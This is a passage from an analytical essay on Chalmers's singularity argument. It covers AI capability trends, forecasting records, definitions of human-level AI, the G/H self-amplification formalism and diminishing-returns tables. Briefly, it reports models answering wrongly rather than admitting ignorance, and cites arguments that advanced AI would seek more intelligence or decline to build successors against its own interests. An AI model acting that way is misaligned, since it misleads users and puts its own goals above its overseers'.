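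A more basic limit is that automatic scoring only works for tasks with a clear result. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is also easier on such tasks, so the measure may favour what models do best. METR's November update therefore included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

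Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is widening. Data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support the first claim. In October 2026 agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50 per cent horizon on this work was probably no more than a few hours. That is perhaps a tenth of METR's highest figure, though the tasks and the estimates of human time differ.

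But the same data also show rapid growth. In March agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed 35 per cent of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam may be right that people who extrapolate from METR's chart expect too much too soon, but step one requires only that growth continue, even if it is slower and starts from a lower level.

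Someone would still have to explain why the growth should continue. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including data on training and computing power. It found no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Outsiders cannot easily check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if it is correct, it covers only one year, while step one requires progress to continue until machines match humans, and each further advance may require more research than the last.

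### The record of recent forecasts

The early forecasters in the table above mostly expected too much, but recent forecasters have typically expected too little. Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

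| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
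| First solution by AI of an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the two tests were well above most people's but still far too low. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He therefore often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

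The faster trend probably caused most of these misses, so they are not independent of each other. They also cover only a short period and mainly things that are easy to count. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

Forecasts can also look less accurate partway through the forecast period than they do at the end. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest 50 per cent time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, up from five for the previous model (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the longest time horizon in METR's November report is 27 hours, close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

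The recent record is good evidence that AI has not already stalled, but it is weaker evidence about the next 20 years, because forecasters who have just been too pessimistic may now overcorrect.

### The brain as proof that it can be done

Chalmers's emulation argument does not need a trend. To emulate a brain, in his sense, is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument has three premises:

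1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. He sees no reason to make an exception for the brain, since every other organ seems to be a machine. The philosopher J. R. Lucas disagreed, citing Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system able to do basic arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Lucas thought that a human could see such truths, and so could do something that no machine can. Another objection is that a non-physical mind affects what the brain does. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this one. He still considers it the most important remaining objection, and does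 not regard the matter as entirely settled.

Chalmers bases the second premise on the claim that one can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes. Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer could emulate human thought. Chalmers replied that an AI need not be an ordinary computer. If the brain uses special quantum processes, as Penrose thinks, engineers could in principle build something else that uses them. Human-level AI would then still be possible, but if Penrose were right, we could infer little from the progress of ordinary computers about when such a machine would arrive.

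The weak point of the premise is the phrase "before long". Simulating a brain is possible in principle, but nobody has the computing power to do it molecule by molecule. An emulation has to leave out most of the detail, and it is unclear how much it can safely omit. Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists considered Kurzweil's dates for brain emulation too optimistic.

John Searle and Ned Block attacked the third premise, arguing that even a perfect emulation might have no mind or real intelligence. Chalmers answered that, for this argument, one can define intelligence purely by behaviour, because the singularity depends on what machines do.

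### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument starts from the fact that evolution produced human-level intelligence through variation and selection, without foresight. People can plan, so they should be able to produce the same result much faster.

One objection is that evolution had help, from a superior intelligence or from processes that engineers cannot copy. Chalmers specifies that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so anyone who raises this objection has to deny that claim. A more difficult objection is that evolution may have needed a great deal of luck. If intelligent life arose on only one in a trillion suitable planets, everyone able to ask how likely it was would still live on one of those planets and see that evolution had succeeded there. Our existence therefore shows that blind processes can produce intelligence, but not that they do so easily.

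Crows and octopuses are capable problem solvers, though their last common ancestors with humans lived hundreds of millions of years ago and probably had much simpler brains. If some of the ingredients of intelligence evolved several times, they are probably not so rare. But the step from clever animals to humans happened only once, as far as anyone knows.

The two arguments are better at showing that human-level AI is possible than at showing when it will arrive. Neither depends on the methods that laboratories use today. Chalmers listed machine learning as a separate route from emulation, artificial evolution and direct programming, and he doubted only that direct programming would succeed. If machine learning stalls, the other routes remain, though they might take far longer.

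### What could stop progress

Even if human-level AI is possible, people might never build it. Chalmers calls the things that could prevent it "defeaters" and divides them into situational ones, such as disasters and resource shortages, and motivational ones, in which people either do not want to continue developing AI or actively prevent others from doing so. He considers the motivational kind most likely.

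The philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that a catastrophe may come before machines match humans. The objection is stronger the longer human-level AI takes to arrive. Suppose that each year brings a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends technological progress for good. The total risk is then about 4 per cent over 20 years, 18 per cent over a century, and 45 per cent over three centuries. The objection is therefore serious for Chalmers's cautious version of the argument, which allows centuries for the first human-level AI. If human-level AI is only a decade or two away, a catastrophe would have to be likely or very badly timed to prevent it. A disaster that destroyed a few countries or set industry back 50 years would only delay human-level AI, because survivors could start again.

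A deliberate halt would be hard to achieve because several companies and countries are building AI, and each has a reason to continue if the others do. Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the risks would not lead the US government to block the research, since blocking it would only make a foreign power more likely to succeed first. Anthropic faced a similar tension in November 2026. Its chief executive had called for a slower pace, as Infobae reported, while its models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate.

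Governments might still agree to halt AI development after a serious accident, and they could enforce a halt more easily while training depends on a few very large data centres. But only a permanent halt would refute step one, because a one-year pause would delay human-level AI by roughly a year. Chalmers doubted that anyone could prevent human-level AI indefinitely.

### How little step one has to claim

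Step one includes no date and no growth rate, so AI could slow down a great deal without making it false. Take a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, which is six doublings above the 27 hours that METR reported. At the current pace, six doublings take less than two years. If progress became ten times slower, they would take about 18. (A model with such a horizon on METR's tasks would not necessarily match humans in general.)

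Many AI sceptics therefore accept step one. In the 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect an AI that could solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. That researcher was pessimistic about speed but still expected AI to keep improving for 30 years. Someone who rejects step one has to expect progress to stop everywhere and never resume.

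## What would it mean for a machine to match a human, and has one done so?

The second step of the argument is that machines will match humans. People who agree about what AI can do still disagree about whether this has happened, because they have different levels in mind. In expert surveys cited in Aguilera Briones's *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the median forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. That is a gap of 69 years between two milestones that sound almost the same.

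### Where to set the threshold

Chalmers set his lowest level at the average human, which is an ambiguous standard. A machine might meet it by equaling the typical person at each task, or by making up for failures at some tasks with better performance at others. His AI+ level, above the most intelligent human, is still less demanding than Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass everyone at everything. The most intelligent person alive is worse than thousands of specialists at their own specialities, so a machine could plausibly count as AI+ without meeting Good's definition.

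William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), compare all AI systems with all human researchers. They define AI research effort as the research-relevant thinking that all active AI systems contribute at a given time, and measure it by how many remote human researchers would contribute the same amount. By this measure, AI matches humans when it adds as much as doubling the number of human researchers would.

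Running more AI systems can bring AI much of the way to matching the world's human researchers. A hundred thousand systems at the level of human experts would equal about 1 per cent of the world's roughly ten million researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated from early 2025 trends that the number of systems that could run at a fixed level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a hundred thousand would become ten million in less than 18 months.

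However, counting equivalent researchers can mislead. The same paper estimates that experimental methods would have needed 300 billion hours of research to produce the protein structures that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted in a year. That work would take ten million researchers 15 years at 2,000 hours a year each, but AlphaFold did not make the rest of science 15 times faster. The definition of parity avoids this problem by counting the effect on total research output, though that effect is harder to observe.

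The narrowest threshold is AI research alone. The table compares all five.

| Threshold | What it requires | Enough to take over AI research? |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | One system equals a typical person | No, since a typical person cannot do AI research |
| Best human | One system exceeds the most intelligent person | Probably, if general intelligence carries over to AI research |
| All intellectual activities | One system surpasses the best specialist in every field | Yes, but it asks for much more than that |
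| Humanity's research effort | All AI systems together contribute as much as all human researchers | Probably, if they are good at AI research in particular |
| AI research alone | AI systems do the work of AI researchers at a competitive cost | Yes, by definition |

Step 3a, the rapid rise in machine ability, requires only that machines match humans at AI research. Such a system could improve its successors even if it were worse than humans at unrelated tasks, such as writing novels. Step 3b, the transformation of the world, also requires other abilities, such as doing science or running companies, but machines could acquire these during step 3a.

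Even the narrow threshold leaves open which researchers the machine has to match. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, exceptional researchers in some fields can be hundreds of times more productive than their peers, and large numbers do not always make up for the difference. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. If AI research resembles that game, a million copies of a mediocre researcher might not replace the few people a laboratory depends on.

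### Is intelligence one thing?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists explain this by a general factor, g, while critics consider g a statistical artefact. Chalmers listed several reasons to doubt that "more intelligent than a human" has a definite meaning. There may be many ways of evaluating a mind, none of which deserves to be called intelligence. The concept may work for humans but not for machines. Or abilities that correlate in humans may not correlate in artificial systems.

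The doubt about correlations is probably the most serious, because it remains even if g is real in people. An employer can assume that someone with a doctorate in mathematics can follow simple instructions, but would have to check whether a machine equally good at mathematics could.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and attacked it in a post for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. He complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, which he considered a grave sin in philosophy. When people in the audience objected that intelligence is hard to define and harder to measure, Chalmers answered that the argument did not depend on intelligence. It needed only a quantity G, which Pigliucci called "unspecified", linked to an unspecified set of capacities by an unspecified function.

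The complaint may have been fairer to the talk than it is to the 2010 paper. The paper defines the three levels, though only relative to humans and mice, and specifies the function that links G to the other capacities. But it does not show that any real capacity has the properties of G.

### Chalmers's G and H

In the original argument, intelligence is both the capacity that amplifies itself and the capacity we care about. Chalmers separates these into G and H. Systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems that have G. H is a capacity we care about, such as scientific ability. If people can create systems with more G than they have, and enough G always brings more H, then both will explode unless a defeater prevents it.

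The formal version makes the assumptions exact. Let G(x) be the amount of the capacity that system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest value of G in any system that x is able to create. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if it meets two conditions:

1. G′(us) > G(us), so people can create something with more G than they have.
2. Among the systems that descend from us through ever higher values of G, G′ rises at least in proportion to G. If system a has more G than system b, then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

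Suppose people build a first machine with δ times their own G, where δ is greater than 1. By the second condition, G′ for this machine is at least δ times G′ for people. People created the first machine, so their G′ is at least as high as its G. The machine can therefore create a successor with at least δ times its own G. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so after n generations G is at least δⁿ times the human level. A hundredfold increase takes 49 generations if δ is 1.1 and seven if δ is 2.

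The link between G and H can be much weaker. Chalmers requires only that for every level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it, so H can grow much more slowly than G. If each doubling of scientific ability required a millionfold increase in G, each doubling would take 145 generations at a δ of 1.1. H would still rise without limit, but few people would call that an explosion.

He also weakens the assumptions in other ways. They need to hold only for one type of system, and only for enough generations to get far beyond humans. G doesn't have to bring H directly, as long as it brings the ability to create systems with H. For example, a better designer of minds is not necessarily happier, but may be better at designing happy minds.

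He suggests programming ability as a possible G and some specific reasoning ability as H. The first condition seems to hold. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, by early 2025 only about 200 active users of the competition site Codeforces had a higher rating than the best AI systems. Most of the people who built those systems were presumably not among the 200, so they had created better competitive programmers than themselves.

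The second condition is much more doubtful. Writing correct programs quickly is only part of building a better AI. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, find suitable training data and pay for computing power. A system that is 10 per cent better at programming contests may therefore produce a successor that is only slightly better at them. The capacities that are easiest to measure tend to be the least plausible choices for G. A broader capacity, such as the ability to do AI research as a whole, is more likely to amplify itself, but nobody has a simple rating for it.

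The reply shows that the argument doesn't need the concept of general intelligence. It also changes step two, which must now compare machines with humans in G. But it replaces one disputed concept with two empirical claims, that some capacity amplifies itself and that it brings other abilities with it, and either could be false.

### Problems of ordering and scale

Toby Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that intelligence is hard to measure, or even to model, partly because people do not agree on how to rank AI systems. If one system is better at mathematics and another at conversation, neither ranks higher until someone decides how much each ability counts. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, measure the abilities separately but do not show how much each should count.

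The ordering problem affects some thresholds more than others. A machine that is at least as good as every person at everything ranks above humans however their abilities are weighted, so Good's definition is demanding but fairly clear. A machine that is better than the average person at some things and worse at others has no definite rank. Matching humans in AI research requires fewer weights because it is only one field, though it also combines many skills.

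People who agreed on the order would still have to decide what numbers to assign, and Ord thinks far fewer researchers recognise this second problem. His example is the Elo rating, which measures the strength of chess players and programs. Elo is a logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of winning, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. The table shows a hypothetical program that gains 100 points a year on an opponent of fixed strength, with draws ignored.

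| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won | Games played per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 11 |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 101 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 1,001 |

Chess programs' progress is linear when measured in Elo and exponential when measured in the odds of winning, while the share of games they win levels off. All three measures describe the same games, so someone who says chess programs improve exponentially may not disagree with someone who says they improve linearly.

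Chalmers's condition for self-amplification also depends on the scale. Suppose each system can build one with twice its own ability, so that abilities run 1, 2, 4, 8. Going from the system with ability 2 to the one with ability 4 doubles both the system's own ability and the ability of the system it can build (from 4 to 8), so the condition holds. If we instead number the same systems 1, 2, 3, 4, the same step multiplies the system's own number by 1.5 (from 2 to 3), but multiplies the number of the system it can build by only 1.33 (from 3 to 4), so the condition fails. Chalmers saw this difficulty for measures of intelligence and answered that the measure has to fit our intuitive sense of how intelligent systems are, which helps only if people's intuitions agree about ratios.

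Thorstad grants the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument, except when claims about it involve large numbers. If someone claims that machine intelligence has grown 33-million-fold in 50 years, he thinks it is fair to ask what notion of intelligence could make that claim true and still support the singularity argument.

Some measures reach infinity even when performance improves only steadily. Suppose a system fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, and this rate falls by two percentage points a year. It performs an average of 10 tasks per failure at the start, 25 after three years and 50 after four. After five years it never fails, so the number of tasks per failure is infinite. A chart of this number would look like a singularity, although the success rate has only risen from 90 to 100 per cent.

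Engineers use a similar measure, the mean time between failures, which is infinite for a system that never fails. Ord calls this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, a physics term for a singularity that comes from the way something is measured. He considers METR's time horizons somewhat similar. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be worse than people at learning from few examples or at creative work.

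The choice of scale matters much less for step two than for step three. A chess program overtakes a human at the same moment whether one measures skill by Elo, odds or the share of games won, because all three rank players in the same order. But claims that machines will rise "far" above humans, or that each generation will improve in proportion to the last, depend on the scale.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

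In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, rather than how skilled it is. His definition takes into account the system's priors (what it knows before it starts learning), its experience and how difficult it is to generalise to the tasks. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice at an unfamiliar game, the more intelligent one ends up playing better.

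Chollet's reason is that developers can use enough built-in knowledge or training data to make a system perform very well at almost any chosen task, while it remains unable to cope with a new one. On this view, a chess program that has played millions of games may have great skill and little intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

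Today's models would compare poorly with humans if all their training were counted. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated very roughly that training a language model takes 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses by adulthood.

The feedback loop may not need efficient learners. Even if a machine needed an enormous amount of training to become a good AI researcher, developers could then copy it. But research often leads to problems for which there is little training data. A system that learns slowly could be excellent at known methods and still fall behind people when the work requires new ones. Chollet's measure is therefore a good guide to whether progress would continue once known methods are no longer enough.

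### What AI could do in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because testers have tried it on many different abilities. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects its results, including these:

| Test | Ability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Expert-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
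| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | 59.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Questions across many disciplines | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Business tasks that involve several applications | 41.4% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Few people could answer half the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers far more subjects than anyone studies, whereas a competent office worker could probably do many of the tasks on AutomationBench. Judging whether a machine matches people requires knowing how people score on the same test.

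ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, includes such a comparison. It puts the player in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and how the game behaves, and plan a series of moves. People can solve all the games. Alberto's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent three months later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. Astra also used fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels.

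In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects, while the second set-up preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that many researchers object to the higher score because rival developers cannot use the second set-up. An earlier OpenAI model showed a similar gap, scoring 7.8 per cent in the official set-up and 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied at the time that general-purpose settings are acceptable if all customers can use them and testers report the settings and cost. People keep their memories during a game, so the higher score seems fairer for comparing models with humans, though the standard score is probably better for comparing different companies' models.

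Astra's other results improved much less. It scored 61 on an overall index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Live Science also reports that it did worse than its predecessor at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning across long documents, and that it fell in the ranking on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Critics of general intelligence warned of this kind of weak correlation, here between learning new games and other abilities, and it is a reason to doubt that a rise in Chalmers's G would soon raise every H.

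Models also guess when they do not know the answer. AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures the share it answered wrongly instead of admitting it did not know. The rate was 51 per cent for Astra at maximum effort, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model with Astra's rate answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, it would answer about 20 of the other 40 wrongly and decline the rest, so about a quarter of the answers it gave would be wrong. A human researcher who guessed half the time when they did not know the answer would need close supervision.

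The best systems are far better at mathematics than most human experts. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. As AGI Society points out, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the combined best results of different models as the ability of one machine.

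### The debate over whether human-level AI exists

Some people think machines reached the human level before Astra. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argue that it does (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that "by reasonable standards" artificial systems with general intelligence now exist.

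Chen and colleagues weighed the evidence in tiers, as one might when judging a person, instead of looking for a single decisive test. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises the tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues held that the best language models had already met the first two. They did not think general intelligence required the third, since few humans meet it. The Navier–Stokes proof, which came seven months later, is at least some evidence for the third tier too.

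Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed. George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) explains Agüera y Arcas's reasoning, which treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. Predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a model which masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. If AGI means only generality, this is a good case for dating its arrival early, but a system can be general without being good enough at anything to replace a researcher.

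When Astra appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither defined AGI or offered a test for it, and that no generally accepted test exists.

Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, who worked on AGI long before the term was popular, disagree that a machine has matched a human. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet and should learn much better than people from far less. Goertzel finds that Astra helps him work faster but does nothing he could not do himself and lacks a creative spark. Bach's objection relies on something like Chollet's definition. Goertzel's standard is high, because a machine that could do everything a capable researcher can, only faster, would more than satisfy step two.

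The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten tasks and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, even though the model nearly completed its test. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Earlier in 2026, he named continual learning, memory and consistency among the problems researchers still had to solve.

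A philosophical blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), questions the debate itself. It objects that Chen and colleagues slip from general intelligence to AGI, as if these were the same. Aguilera Briones shows how much depends on such choices. He takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and applies several families of definitions to it, using evidence from 2024 and 2025:

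- Definitions based on task performance support the claim.
- Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, psychological test profiles and Chollet's learning efficiency do not.
- Economic definitions give no verdict without evidence that AI is replacing labour.
- A sceptical position refuses to answer yes or no.

He concludes that better evidence about AI's abilities may not end the dispute, because people who use different definitions value different achievements. The response to Astra supports his conclusion. In 2025 the best entry in the ARC competition scored 24 per cent, which was a natural reason to deny that AI could learn like a person. The near-perfect score a year later, on a newer version of the test, changed few of the verdicts.

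Chen and colleagues may well be right, but that would settle little about the singularity argument. If a system already equals an average human overall, the first of Chalmers's levels arrived well before 2040, the earliest date that would not have surprised him. But the feedback loop depends on AI being able to do the work of AI researchers, and someone can believe that AGI arrived in 2023 and still think machines are far from being able to do that work.

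### A date for each ability

Machines match humans in one ability at a time, so step two has no single date. Calculators passed people at arithmetic long ago, and chess programs had passed the best players by the end of the twentieth century. During 2026, models went from near zero to human level, or close to it, at learning unfamiliar games. They still failed more than half the time on AutomationBench, a test of office work that involves several programs.

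The order of the dates may depend on whether a computer can check a model's answers. Ord thinks performance may plateau on tasks where it can't, and Marcus also expects Astra to do best in areas where answers are checkable. This would explain why a proof of a famous theorem could come before reliable customer service. But a gap on one test can close within months, so the order so far is only a rough guide to what comes next.

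Because AI's abilities are uneven, there will probably never be a machine that is simply equal to a person. By the time AI catches up in its weakest ability, it will be far ahead in most others. A system that meets Good's standard of surpassing people at everything would already be superhuman in mathematics, speed and breadth of knowledge. Part of the rise above human level will therefore have happened through ordinary progress, before AI matches people in its last remaining ability. Someone who dates step two by that last match could mistake this earlier progress for the start of an explosion.

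A machine's weakest abilities also limit what its strongest can achieve. If AI did nine tenths of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only ten times faster. An average of test scores doesn't show this limit, because a very high score in one ability can offset a low score in another. In a real project, the weak ability may hold up everything else.

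The rest of the argument depends most on when machines match people at AI research. If this happens early, the feedback loop could begin while machines are still worse than people at many other tasks, and the improved machines could then catch up on those tasks sooner. It might also happen late, since choosing good research questions is hard to score automatically. AI could then transform much of the economy before it could take over its own development.

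## Why would matching humans lead to a rapid rise in machine intelligence?

Step 3a is the claim that machine intelligence will soon rise far above the human level once machines can do the work of AI researchers. The oldest argument for this claim comes from Good, who reasoned that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. Later writers added arguments based on how fast such machines could run, how cheaply people could copy them, and how hard further progress would be.

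### The gap in Good's argument

Chalmers spells out Good's reasoning. An ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than any that people can design. So if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it can design a machine better than itself. That second machine is also a better designer, so it can design a still better one, and so on.

Good's reasoning does not establish how much better each machine is than the last. Suppose that the second machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the first, the third is 1 per cent more intelligent than the second, the fourth gains 0.1 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as the reasoning requires, but none is ever 12 per cent more intelligent than the first. For an explosion, each machine has to improve on its predecessor by about as much as the predecessor improved on the one before, and being a better designer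 than a human does not guarantee this.

A smaller gap in the argument is that Good's definition compares the machine with individuals, but large teams build AI systems with the help of earlier machines. A machine could surpass every member of a team and still be a worse designer than the team. Running many copies of the machine would probably solve this, though the argument would then depend on the number of machines as well as their intelligence.

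### Extending the method

Chalmers divides the rise into two stages. In the first, AI at the level of an average human soon leads to AI above the level of the most intelligent human. This is his extension premise. He calls a method of producing AI "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If the first method to reach the human level is extendible, people will soon improve it past that level. This is true almost by definition, so the premise depends on whether the method will be extendible.

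Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't be improved to create greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one example, because, as Chalmers points out, getting better at sex does not produce smarter babies. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more accurate emulation of an ordinary person would still have ordinary intelligence. But emulation could help indirectly. Researchers could run the emulation on faster hardware, try out changes to it, or use it to study how intelligence works.

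Machine learning is a better candidate because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. In chess, competitive programming and mathematics, machines passed most or all human experts and kept improving, so the human level does not seem to be a natural stopping point. But a computer can check the results in these fields, and the same methods may not extend as easily to choosing research questions.

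Chalmers does not find it very plausible that humans are at a peak of intelligence, or that our ability to create intelligence runs out at exactly our own level. Either could be raised as an objection to the extension premise. As he noted in his 2012 reply to critics, the premise requires the method to extend only a small distance beyond the human level. Most of the difficulty in his case is therefore in the step that follows.

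### The argument by induction

The second stage, amplification, goes from slightly above the human level to far above it. Chalmers argues for it by mathematical induction, which works like a row of dominoes: if the first one falls, and each one knocks over the next, they all fall. Let AI₁ be the first machine above the human level, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. The argument then has three premises:

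1. If there is AI above the human level, there is an AI₁.
2. Each machine in the series will, absent defeaters, create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ.
3. If the series goes on without end, it reaches superintelligence.

The first premise is true by definition. The third could fail if δ is a fixed amount. If δ is a tenth of the human level, for example, 100 times human intelligence is 990 steps away. Chalmers therefore suggests treating δ as a ratio, so that each machine's intelligence is a multiple of the last one's.

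The argument depends mainly on its second premise, which relies on the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. By the same reasoning as for Chalmers's G, if people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, it can build a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on.

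Shrinking gains show how much depends on the thesis. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with gains of 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. The table sets human intelligence at 1 and compares this series with others that start with a 10 per cent gain.

| Later gains | After 10 generations | After 49 generations | Generations needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.59 | 107 | 49 |
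| Each 98% as large as the last | 2.40 | 21 | 144 |
| Each 90% as large as the last | 1.88 | 2.64 | Never (limit 2.65) |
| Each half as large as the last | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never (limit 1.21) |
| 10% divided by the generation number | 1.33 | 1.55 | About 60 billion billion |

With constant gains, the series passes 100 times the human level in 49 generations, but if the gains halve each time, it stops at about 21 per cent above the human level. Much milder shrinkage is also enough to prevent an explosion. The series can reach 131 times the human level if each gain is 98 per cent as large as the last, but only about 26 times if each is 97 per cent as large. The series in the last row has no ceiling, but it would take so long to reach 100 times the human level that this hardly matters.

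McDermott objected to amplification on the grounds that the gains may shrink in this way. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each machine has to exceed the last by at least δ. He is right that the induction is valid, but the definitions can't guarantee that such machines will exist, so McDermott's objection still applies to the second premise.

McDermott also said that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers agreed that one method would probably not be enough, but expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods.

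The second premise also assumes that each machine will use its ability. Chalmers allowed that a machine might not want to build a successor, either because people designed it that way or because it realised that a successor would be against its interests. A wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong says that Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom think most advanced systems would seek more intelligence, since it helps with almost any goal. This is a better reason for a machine to improve itself than to build a separate successor that might have different goals. Chalmers counts such a refusal as a defeater, so it limits what his conclusion predicts without making the premise false.

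### Is a better mind a proportionately better designer?

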